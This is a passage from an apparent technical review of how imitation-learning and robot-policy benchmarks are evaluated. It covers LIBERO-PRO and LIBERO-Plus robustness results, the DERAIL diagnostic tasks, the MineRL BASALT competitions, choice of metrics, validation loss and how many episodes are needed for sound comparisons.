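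In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores mostly reflect memorisation. The test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions as the training tasks, and differ only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts that are hard to see. LIBERO-PRO varies five things: the objects' look or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the background.

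They tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, and reported that the models scored above 90% on the original tasks. (Yin and colleagues' lower figure for OpenVLA may refer to a different version.) Two of the five changes, new positions and new tasks, caused the collapse. When the objects in the Goal suite were moved, the success rate was 0% for OpenVLA and π0 and 38% for π0.5. In a separate test of distance, the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, compared with about 0.4 for π0.5.

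In November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, averaged the π0.5 results over the four suites. They compared them with a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, which they had trained on LIBERO by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. Success rates are in percent:

| Condition | π0.5, trained on demonstrations | Qwen3.8-27B, trained by reinforcement learning |
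|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Objects restyled | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |

π0.5 averages 53.3% over the four changes, but it scored very high on two and very low on the other two, so the average doesn't describe its performance on any of them. *LIBERO-PRO* also mentions severe sensitivity to small changes in wording, but the 95.8% doesn't support that for π0.5.

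The last column is weak evidence about which imitation method is best, because this model practised in the simulator with the true success signal. It does show that a policy can complete more than half of the changed tasks from the same kind of information, camera images and an instruction, so the tasks are not impossible or hopelessly unclear.

### LIBERO-Plus by type of change

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 changed versions of the LIBERO tasks, in seven categories. All the models below trained only on the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for ABot-M0. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (a different Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports those for Fast-WAM and WM-MoT. The rest come from Yin and colleagues. Scores are success rates in percent, and those for the seven categories are rounded to whole numbers.

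| Model | Original | Camera angle | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1 | 4 | 23 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 29 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 14 | 6 | 59 | 85 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 53.6 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 19 | 46 | 70 | 83 | 46 | 30 | 63 | 49.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56 | 32 | 80 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 74 | 69.6 |
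| WM-MoT | 97.9 | 60 | 54 | 92 | 98 | 96 | 72 | 75 | 76.2 |
| SimpleMemVLA | 97.5 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 96 | 97 | 74 | 78 | 78.4 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75 | 66 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 94 | 90 | 79 | 80.0 |

The last five models score within about a point of one another on the original tasks, but their scores on the changed tasks range from 49.1% to 80.0%. ABot-M0, which has the lowest original score of the five, has the highest score on the changed tasks.

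New lighting and backgrounds are a minor problem for most recent models, but changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting pose are much harder. ABot-M0 lost 36 points when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. Tang and colleagues' model, which learned by trial and error, lost 36.5 points under the same kind of change, so the difficulty isn't limited to imitation learning.

The overall score also hides opposite strengths. SimpleMemVLA beats WM-MoT by 17 points on camera angle but loses to it by 23 on wording. A different mix of variants could reverse their overall ranking, so benchmarks should report a separate score for each category.

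LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO measure different things. Tang and colleagues report that π0.5 lost 11.2 points on LIBERO-Plus but 43.6 on LIBERO-PRO. They point out that LIBERO-Plus mainly alters what the robot observes, whereas LIBERO-PRO also alters the goal and the layout. A policy that recognises a familiar scene under odd lighting can still succeed by repeating a memorised movement, but that movement fails when the bottle and the soup have swapped places.

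Comparing whole models doesn't isolate the imitation method, because the models also differ in size and prior training. *What Matters for World Modeling* includes a better-controlled comparison of four designs that make a policy predict future images as well as actions. All four used the same base network and training procedure. They scored between 97.6% and 98.6% on the original LIBERO tasks, and between 72.9% and 76.2% on the changed tasks in LIBERO-Plus. WM-MoT rose from third on LIBERO to first on LIBERO-Plus, while the best design on LIBERO fell to third, so someone choosing from LIBERO scores alone would not have picked the design that did best on the changed tasks.

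### Finding out which inputs a policy uses

A policy that ignores an input can pass any test in which that input should make no difference. For instance, a high score on reworded instructions could mean that the policy understands paraphrases or that it ignores the words. A second test, in which the new instruction calls for different behaviour, distinguishes these cases. MAGICAL includes both kinds of test. An agent that ignores colour does well when it only has to push a block into a corner, but fails when it has to match blocks to a coloured region.

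Zhou and colleagues used the salad dressing task to test directly whether the robot ignored its inputs. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the spot where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot made nearly the same movement as before.

These examples make poor test scores because no demonstration shows a robot declining to act, so the recordings don't define the right response to a missing bottle. The examples also don't prove that such policies ignore language in general. π0.5 scores 98% on the Goal suite, where the objects and layout stay the same while the goal changes. A policy that ignored the instruction would succeed there in about one task out of ten. Together with π0.5's 0.75% on new tasks, this suggests that it uses the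 instruction to choose among movements it has already learned.

Yin and colleagues ran a more convincing test, in which the edited input had a clear correct response. They tested SimpleMemVLA, a policy that takes a video of the episode so far as input. In one task, the robot has to remember which cover hides a red block. The experimenters cut the footage of the block being covered and substituted footage from another episode, where it went under a different cover. The policy then chose the cover shown in the substituted footage. When the new footage showed the same cover as the original, the choice didn't change, which suggests that the splicing alone did not make the policy choose at random. In a counting task, hiding one completed pick made the policy count one fewer and pick once more.

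The same swap suits policies that receive a demonstration when they are tested, such as those in *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Each policy gets a video of a person doing a task, or a detailed caption of it, and has to achieve the same thing in its own scene. To check whether a policy uses the video, a designer can choose a scene where two tasks are possible and replace the video of one with the video of the other. A policy that follows the demonstration should switch tasks, while one that relies on the scene will carry on with the original. The results should include success rates for both tasks, because the new video could lower success on the original task without making the policy switch.

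*The Imitator Game* itself varies how far the robot's scene differs from the video. At level 0 the scenes match, at level 1 the objects have moved, and at level 2 the robot has different objects of the same kind. At level 3 it has to use something with another function, such as a tap instead of a teapot to fill a cup. Four models attempted five tasks on a real robot after training on other tasks and then on ten demonstrations of each new one. Human judges counted the successes:

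| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| XSkill | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| ACT | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Zhou, Cai and colleagues describe performance as stable up to level 2 and collapsing at level 3. That fits the results for XSkill, which learns skills shared by people and robots. But the average of the other three methods declines gradually, from 0.38 to 0.29, and ACT does equally well at levels 2 and 3. Unfamiliar tasks caused a larger drop, with the best success rate in simulation at 0.81 on training tasks and 0.13 on new tasks without extra demonstrations.

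### When the demonstrations leave the goal open

A policy can fail in changed conditions because the demonstrations are ambiguous, rather than because the method is flawed. Suppose every demonstration shows a robot pushing a red square from the lower-right corner to the upper-left. The demonstrator may want the square in the upper-left corner, or in whichever corner is opposite its start, or may care only about red squares. The recordings fit all three explanations. If the square starts somewhere else in the test and the policy pushes it to the "wrong" corner, the policy fits a different explanation from the one the designer assumed, and learning the same recordings more accurately would not correct it.

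Toyer and colleagues left out changes that would create this problem. Their corner task has no Layout variant, and its block always starts near the lower right. In the task of matching blocks to a region, the number of blocks can change, but there is always one region, because with two the robot couldn't know which to fill. They also chose starting arrangements that rule out obvious misreadings of the goal. They held that a person who had watched a few demonstrations should be able to understand the goal well enough to solve the variants.

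Failures are easier to interpret when a test varies one factor at a time. If a policy fails only when the colours change, a reader can check whether the demonstrations show that colour is irrelevant. If colour, position and number all change at once, the reader cannot tell which change caused the failure.

Testing one change at a time can miss failures that appear only when changes are combined, so a benchmark also needs a few combined tests. If three changes each leave 80% of the original success rate and act independently, all three together should leave about 51%. A much lower result would mean the changes make each other worse. This check works only if the policy still succeeds some of the time under each single change. In MAGICAL, the Layout variant alone already brought success on most tasks close to zero, so the All variant adds little information.

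Even when a variant isolates one factor, the demonstrations may not determine what the learner should do in it. A designer can check by showing people the same recordings and asking them to attempt the variant. If 60% of them push the block to the upper left and 40% to the opposite corner, the variant is unfair and the designer should remove it. Adding demonstrations can also resolve the ambiguity. A few recordings with blue and green blocks show that colour doesn't matter, and yellow blocks can then serve as the test.

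A written instruction removes much of the ambiguity as well. "Pick up the salad dressing" identifies the target wherever the bottle stands, so π0.5's score of 20.8% after the objects swapped places is a real failure. The cause could be the learning method or too little variation in the bottle's position across the demonstrations. To find out, a designer can collect the same number of demonstrations with the bottle in many places, retrain, and test with the bottle in places that neither dataset contains.

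## Choosing between small diagnostic tasks and open-ended ones

When a robot reaches for the spot where a bottle used to stand, it takes several more experiments to find out why. Some researchers avoid that work by building tasks so small that a failure has few possible causes. Others prefer open-ended tasks that only a person can judge. They think the main problem with common environments is the automatic score, because anyone who can compute it can also tune a method to it.

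### One ability per task

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) introduces ten small tasks that form the diagnostic part of seals. It compares them to unit tests, the short checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. Each task should test one ability and be as simple as possible, and the full set should cover many abilities.

RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm accounts for chance. The agent can reach the goal by a safe route or take a shortcut that half the time leads to a state with a reward of −100. An older method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward by assuming that a demonstrator follows a path τ with probability proportional to e^R(τ), where R(τ) is the path's total reward. A successful shortcut reaches the goal one step sooner and earns one more point, so the formula makes it e (about 2.7) times as likely as the safe route, even though the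 demonstrator can't control whether the shortcut succeeds. The method did badly on RiskyPath, and a later version that corrects the assumption did well.

EarlyTerm tests whether an algorithm is biased towards long or short episodes. The agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. One version gives a reward of +1 per step and the other gives −1.

In InitShift, the demonstrator starts at the root of a small tree and always goes right, to a leaf worth 2 points. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 point and going right loses 1. Methods that learned a reward for state–action pairs learned to favor going right and did worse than random. The demonstrations don't show which action is better on the left branch, so the task can't rank imitation methods. It can distinguish them from methods in which a person compares the learner's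 own attempts.

Parabola tests continuous control. The agent moves along the x-axis in steps of 0.05 and adjusts its height to follow the curve y = Ax² + Bx + C, with new coefficients in every episode. BC scored close to a random policy, although it had 500,000 steps of expert data. Freire and colleagues suggest that BC generalises less well to new states than methods that learn a reward. Covariate shift may also contribute. If the expert never leaves the curve, the right change in height is always

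0.05 × (A(2x + 0.05) + B)

which doesn't depend on the current height. A clone can therefore fit the recordings perfectly without learning to return to the curve, and its errors add up.

### Same algorithm, different code

Freire and colleagues tested BC, GAIL, AIRL, two older reward-learning methods, and DRLHP, which learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of attempts. They ran three public implementations of GAIL and two of AIRL, with 15 seeds each.

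Two of the GAIL implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm when the reward was +1 per step and did worse than random when it was −1. The third did the opposite. On Parabola, one version of AIRL came close to the expert and the other did worse than random. Two papers could therefore both report "GAIL" results on Hopper from programs with opposite biases, so benchmark results should name the code as well as the algorithm.

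The suite also helped reveal a design flaw in DRLHP, whose results varied widely between seeds. One clue came from NoisyObs, a task where the agent has to find the centre of a grid while its observation includes irrelevant random numbers. DRLHP's average return was higher with 50 of these numbers than with 5, even though more noise shouldn't improve performance.

Freire and colleagues conjectured that the comparisons were too similar. DRLHP compares attempts by its current policy, so once the policy settles on a route, new comparisons add little information. If the policy later reaches a better state, the reward model has not been trained on that state and will probably assign it too low a reward. The policy then learns to avoid that state, so no later comparison corrects the error. Adding noise made the attempts more varied.

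Freire and colleagues tried three remedies: training the policy more slowly, taking 10% random actions while collecting attempts to compare, and adding a bonus for unfamiliar states. All three helped on Branching, where the agent must make ten correct choices in a row between two options, which a random agent does about once in 1,024 episodes. On every task, adding random actions did about as well as the unmodified algorithm or much better. The bonus did poorly on Parabola and on a navigation task, perhaps because the agent explored too much. A single large benchmark would have merged these effects into one score. However, they tested the remedies only on the small tasks, so their results don't show whether random actions would fix DRLHP on a robot.

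### Tasks that nobody can score with a formula

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, chose the opposite approach. BASALT has four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks:

- find a cave;
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build an animal pen next to a village house and get a pair of animals into it;
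- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

The organisers supplied human demonstrations and a short description of each task, but no reward. They chose Minecraft because players pursue so many different goals in it. An agent can stay alive in a Minecraft village without building a house. In many Atari games, by contrast, an agent that doesn't play as intended gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well without seeing a reward. VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* points out that a system could do well at Breakout, a typical case, after learning only "Don't die". The Hopper agent that earned 1,000 points without demonstrations exploited the same weakness.

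To score the agents, a judge watches videos of two of them in the same world and decides which did the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill converts these decisions into scores. It describes each agent's skill by a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, and raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's after each comparison. Leaving out draws, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

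where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is how much an agent's performance varies between episodes. If β is 4 and both uncertainties are 0.7, an agent with a two-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale by subtracting the average rating on each task and dividing by the standard deviation between agents, or by 1 if the standard deviation is less than 1. Without this minimum, the division would turn tiny differences into large ones on a task where all agents behave alike.

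### Tuning against a reward the learner cannot see

Another reason to leave out the reward, Shah writes in *Alignment Newsletter*, is that researchers tune their methods on the true reward and so may overestimate how well those methods would work without it.

Suppose a researcher has 20 HalfCheetah demonstrations and suspects that some of them make the learned policy worse. She trains 20 policies, leaving out a different demonstration each time, and checks their returns. She then drops the three demonstrations whose removal raised the return most and reports the improved score. Although the policies weren't trained on the reward, she used it to choose the data, which she couldn't have done on a real task with no reward function.

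Some of the improvement may also be luck. If all the demonstrations are equally good and returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 200 points, the best of 20 runs will still beat the average by about 370 points. Retraining on the chosen data with new seeds would remove the gain due to luck, but any gain from better data would remain.

Tuning training settings works the same way, and the possible gain is large. Orsini and colleagues sampled many configurations of adversarial imitation. On Ant, the 90th percentile had a scaled return of only 0.18, while the 99th percentile had 0.92 and the best had 1.10. Someone who tries 100 random configurations has a 63% chance of finding at least one in the top 1%, but needs the true return to recognise it.

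Imitation learning methods are commonly tuned on the task's reward. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) searched for the settings with the highest average reward over ten trial episodes, taking the best of ten checks during training. It reports that the methods based on cloning did about as well with other settings. Giving every method the same number of tuning attempts therefore somewhat favors methods that are sensitive to their settings, because they gain more from tuning on the reward.

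In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), Hussenot and colleagues object to choosing settings by reward, because if the reward were available, one could train on it directly instead of imitating. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and found that a proxy for the reward was often good enough for choosing settings. *DataMIL* (2025) reports a similar result for choosing demonstrations. On four Meta-World tasks, selecting data with a proxy led to only slightly lower success than selecting it by running policies and counting successes. A benchmark with a reward can therefore be fair if it requires researchers to choose data and settings by such a proxy and to compute the return only once, at the end.

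BASALT makes tuning harder but not impossible, since a researcher can watch videos and keep whatever looks better. Its lack of a score also slows down honest work. After the first competition, the organisers suspected that some people had not taken part because it was hard to judge whether a change had helped.

### What the competitions found

About 300 people registered in 2021, and Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report these scores for the three winners and the BC baseline:

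| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | BC baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS combined a learned navigation policy with hand-written routines and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. Obsidian used only imitation learning. NotYourRL also trained a reward model, which predicted its training preferences with over 80% accuracy but didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out.

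The order of the three winners means little. KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, and it averaged −0.05 on the other three tasks, against 0.74 for obsidian. The house task did not separate the teams. Each rating also had an uncertainty of around 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of almost half a point, while the winners' averages are 0.12 apart. Shah and colleagues accept that a second evaluation might well change the winners' order.

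In 2022 the organisers added VPT, a large model already trained to play Minecraft, which teams could fine-tune. They also had two skilled players and a random agent judged alongside the entries, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe:

| Agent | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | object detectors, scripts and a fine-tuned VPT | 0.73 |
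| UniTeam | finds the most similar recorded situation and copies the actions | 0.13 |
| BC baseline | VPT fine-tuned on the demonstrations | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | imitation plus human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | imitation plus human preferences | −0.38 |
| Random | – | −1.35 |

On a scale where BC scores 0% and the average human scores 100%, GoUp scored 40% and UniTeam 17%. That leaves far more room for improvement than Hopper or Walker2d does. But GoUp built its houses with hard-coded sequences of actions, and the two teams that learned from human preferences finished just below BC. The rules allowed any method, which suits a contest to solve the tasks, but a comparison of imitation methods on BASALT would have to ban scripts. Otherwise, the ranking would partly measure programming effort.

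### BASALT since 2022

Scores from different competitions can't be compared, because each rating depends on the other agents in the pool. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides videos of 17 agents, including humans, so that judges can compare each new agent with the same opponents. It also includes 361 hours of demonstrations, fixed test worlds and a rule that people must do the final evaluation.

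Researchers still use the tasks, but they don't always apply that rule. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates instead of ratings. Its agent, Mirror, has a video model that generates the next few frames of a good attempt, and a second model that learns by practice which actions produce them. After five hours of play, Mirror did better than every method without hand-written heuristics. BC and two of the 2022 entries drifted into unfamiliar situations on the longer tasks, so BASALT seems to expose covariate shift. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video.

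Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to make waterfalls by learned behaviour alone. The 2021 retrospective describes obsidian's agent as staying near its waterfall after placing it, but that agent used an older simulator with simpler actions. If most learned agents in the current version have a success rate of zero, success rate can't rank them, but judges can still say which of two failures came closer.

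As a compromise, *MineExplorer* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark for language-model agents, uses rules to detect milestones and has people check the results against video. This takes less labor than human comparison, but Shah's objection still applies, because any automatic evaluation can become a reward function.

### Costs

Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm on ten tasks, with 15 seeds per task and 500,000 steps per seed. That makes 75 million steps per algorithm, three times what GAIL used on one walking robot. But the steps take hardly any computation, and a program acts as the expert, so the tasks need almost no human labour.

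Judging the 2022 competition took 273 hours for 3,049 comparisons, or about 16 hours per agent. Each agent was a single trained policy, so repeating the evaluation for 15 seeds, as in *DERAIL*, would take about 240 hours for one method. The 2021 plan put the cost of judging at about $100 per submission, and the organisers later recommended allowing three months for the whole evaluation. Training can be much faster than judging, and the first BC baseline took only a couple of hours on one graphics processor.

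### When to use which

A good result on small tasks is little evidence of how an algorithm will do on large ones, and a bad result can mislead too. BC was near random on Parabola, yet with larger networks and longer training it nearly matched the expert on most MuJoCo tasks. Freire and colleagues used default settings throughout, so an algorithm may have failed a diagnostic only because its settings were wrong.

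BASALT has the opposite weakness, because its scores alone don't show why an agent failed. In 2021, the BC baseline walked up to waterfalls but usually didn't make one. Shah and colleagues plausibly blamed the rarity of the "place water" action in the demonstrations. Asking the judges extra questions helps. Milani and colleagues report that GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people did but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. In the cave task, it searched sensible areas but seemed to have trouble recognising a cave.

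Small tasks are the right choice for writing or changing an algorithm, and for testing any claim about a specific ability. A claim that a method is useful where no reward exists needs an open-ended test, with scripts banned and all settings fixed beforehand. Medium-sized environments, such as Labyrinth, are better for comparing many methods over many seeds, because a program can score the results.

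A claim about why a method works on a complex task needs both kinds of test. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that the fine-tuned VPT agent failed to make waterfalls, pens and houses, and suggests that its memory may have been too short for long plans. A small task could test this. The agent would press a switch that opens one of several doors, wait n steps, and then go through that door with nothing on screen to show which one it was. If the agent fails only when n exceeds its memory, and a version with a longer memory succeeds at both the doors and the waterfall, the explanation is probably right. If the longer memory helps only with the doors, something else is also stopping the agent from making waterfalls.

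## Choosing the measure and running enough episodes

After choosing the tasks, a benchmark's designer has to decide what to record from each episode and how many episodes to run. There are four common measures:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Return | average total reward over the test episodes | the true reward function |
| Task success | share of episodes that meet every goal condition | a success rule for each task |
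| Disagreement with the expert | share of the learner's steps on which the expert would have acted differently | an expert that can label any state |
| Human judgement | share of attempts judged successful, average mark, or share of comparisons won | recordings and judges |

### Where each measure misleads

A learner can earn a high return through behaviour that the expert never showed. HalfCheetah's reward is mostly forward speed, so a learner that runs faster than the expert with a different gait scores higher than a perfect copy of the expert.

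Task success has a similar weakness, because a policy can succeed without imitating. Zhou and colleagues tested this in *The Imitator Game* by replacing the demonstration video with one of an unrelated task and leaving the robot's scene unchanged. ACT still completed the original task 30% of the time, compared with 81% with the right video. Much of its success therefore didn't depend on the demonstration. A diffusion policy's success rate, by contrast, fell from 67% to 0%.

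A success rule also hides differences between attempts on the same side of its threshold. In the kettle task, an attempt succeeds if the cup holds at least 20 units of simulated liquid and no more than 20 have spilled, so spilling 19 units scores the same as spilling none. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the average share of stages completed. On unfamiliar tasks, one version of ACT succeeded in 2% of episodes but completed 13% of the stages on average. A stage counts if the robot passes the stage's threshold at any time, so a robot that lifts the kettle and then drops it keeps the credit for lifting.

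Spencer and colleagues propose disagreement with the expert, in the states the learner reaches, as the standard measure:

E_π[ 1 if π(s) ≠ π_E(s), otherwise 0 ]

If each wrong action loses one point and nothing else affects the return, multiplying the disagreement rate by the episode length T gives the exact gap in return. In most tasks, though, different actions can be equally good. Suppose an agent crosses an open five-by-five grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right. The expert goes right as far as it can and then up, while the learner goes up first and then right. Both need eight moves, but the learner disagrees with the expert on the first four, a disagreement rate of 50%. An expert that picks at random between two good actions would disagree with itself half the time.

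The measure can also be too lenient, since a learner in CLIFF can lose the whole episode through one disagreement in 1,000 steps. Weighting each disagreement by how much return it loses would fix both problems, but the weighted total is just the gap in return, by the performance difference lemma. The unweighted count is still useful as a measure of resemblance, reported beside return or success. With continuous actions, it needs a tolerance within which two actions count as the same.

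Human judges can recognise a good attempt that no rule covers. In *The Imitator Game*, each judge watches the demonstration and two anonymous attempts, decides whether each attempt succeeded, marks each from 0 to 10 and picks the better one. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the win rate. The win rate, like BASALT's ratings, depends on the opponents. A method that beats weak opponents 90% of the time and strong ones 40% has a win rate of 65% in an evenly mixed pool, but 80% if four-fifths of the pool is weak. Average marks can make a poor policy look better than it is. On a real robot, with the scene matching the video, the diffusion policy got an average mark of 5.97 although it succeeded in a third of its attempts.

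### Why validation loss is a weak guide

All four measures require running the policy, which is slow on a real robot. Validation loss, the prediction error on held-out demonstrations, requires only computation. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested how well this loss predicts success for four kinds of policy: ACT, Diffusion Policy, and two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained the policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared 82 checkpoints (saved versions of a policy) using 930 attempts on the robot.

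The four training losses aren't on a common scale, so Cowling also measured action error:

(1 / NHJ) × Σ |predicted joint command − recorded joint command|

The sum covers N recorded frames, the next H steps from each frame, and the arm's J = 6 joints. Within each kind of policy, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success equally well. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error was not reliably related to success.

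Across different kinds of policy, those with lower errors generally succeeded less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of the reason is that errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24.

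SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, since Cowling scored both over 50 steps. Their errors with 200 demonstrations were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the operator moved in every one. Staying still can even improve a policy's score, because many recordings begin with a pause, when the correct prediction is no movement. Cutting these pauses from Diffusion Policy's training data raised its success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while its validation scores got slightly worse. The two versions had different held-out frames, so their validation scores aren't strictly comparable. The room was also darker than in the recordings. In brighter light,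 the same policies trained on untrimmed data started moving in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2 of 50.

These results come from one task on one arm, but a simulated experiment points to a more general cause. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) compared a trained policy with a little noise added at every step to the same policy with more noise added only while the robot was aligning a lid with a box. The squared prediction error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but the success rate fell by 4 points in the first and 40 in the second. Averaging over all steps gives an error in free space the same weight as an error at the critical moment.

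The type of loss also matters. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to repair recorded actions corrupted with noise. Their loss measures this at every noise level, but the robot carries out only the final, cleaned-up action. In Cowling's experiments, the held-out loss rose to between two and five times its first recorded value, while action error stayed about level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

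For behavioural cloning in general, Foster and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer log loss to squared error. With squared error or a count of wrong actions, longer demonstrations don't necessarily reduce the error per step, even with only two candidate policies. The older bound, with its extra factor of T, therefore still applies. This result is about which loss to train on, and doesn't show that held-out log loss ranks finished policies correctly.

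### Choosing checkpoints and settings without the reward

If validation loss is unreliable, researchers are tempted to choose the checkpoint with the best test score. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80% at all ten checkpoints, and a researcher tests each one for ten episodes. There is a 68% chance that at least one checkpoint succeeds in every episode, and the highest of the ten scores is 97% on average.

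Fresh test episodes remove this luck, but the rule still favors unstable methods. Suppose method A succeeds 80% of the time at every checkpoint, while method B's true success rate averages 75% across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so B's best checkpoint succeeds about 90% of the time. B then ranks first, although someone who could not measure success to choose a checkpoint would do better with A.

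The simplest fair rule is to score the last checkpoint, or the average of the last few, for every method. A benchmark can also let researchers select by a substitute for the reward, which Hussenot and colleagues found often works well enough. Choosing the substitute takes care in adversarial imitation, because the learned reward changes during training. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the total learned reward on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d rose and then fell over 3 million steps, while the true return followed a different pattern. A relative version of the learned return tracked the true return much better.

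RACE is a substitute designed for robot checkpoints. Like validation loss, it compares the policy's predictions with held-out successful recordings, but it differs in two ways. First, it lowers a step's score below 1 only if the prediction differs from the recording by more than recorded actions in similar states usually differ from each other. Second, it multiplies the step scores together as the episode proceeds and averages the running product, so an early error lowers the result more than a late one. In a ten-step episode where one step scores 0.5 and the others score 1, the result is 0.55 if the bad step is the second and 0.90 if it is the ninth.

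Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated two-arm tasks, with ten training runs per task, 12 checkpoints per run and 200 episodes per checkpoint. The average rank correlation with success was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for squared action error. RACE's settings differed by task, however. Across three sources of reference recordings, its average correlation was 0.80 with these settings and 0.69 with one shared set. The shared figure is the better guide for a new task, where nobody knows the right settings in advance. RACE only ranks policies, so the chosen policy still has to be run to find its success rate.

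### How many episodes to run

A success rate of 95% over 500 episodes has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.019

or 1.9 points either way. This formula fails near 0% and 100%. It gives no uncertainty at all for 50 successes in 50 episodes, although a policy with a true rate of 94% would achieve that about one time in 20. The Wilson interval, which Cowling used, is safer for small samples and extreme rates.

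Comparing two policies takes more episodes than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 82% | 30 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 90% and 93% | 1,350 |
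| 96.7% and 97.5% | 6,900 |

The first row is close to normal practice on real robots, which *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts at 20 to 40 trials. The last row covers the whole range of recent LIBERO scores listed earlier. In *RoboSeed*, Ma and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes on LIBERO, which gives a margin of about 0.75 points at those success rates.

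Detecting a difference of d in average return between two policies takes about 16 × (σ/d)² episodes per policy, where σ is the standard deviation of return between episodes. If σ is 300 points and d is 100, that is about 140 episodes per policy.

### Training runs and episodes

These numbers apply to two particular trained policies. A claim about methods also has to allow for variation between training runs. With k runs of n episodes each, the standard error of a method's average is

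√( σ_run² / k + σ_episode² / (kn) )

At a success rate of 90%, σ_episode is 30 points. Suppose σ_run is 5 points:

| Runs × episodes | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,350 | 1,350 | 5.1 points |
| 5 × 270 | 1,350 | 2.4 points |
| 10 × 135 | 1,350 | 1.8 points |
| 5 × 10,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 points |

Extra episodes per run soon stop helping, so reducing the error further takes more runs. Detecting a 3-point difference between two methods with this much variation would take about 60 runs per method, with 100 episodes per run. If σ_run were 2 points, 23 runs per method would be enough.

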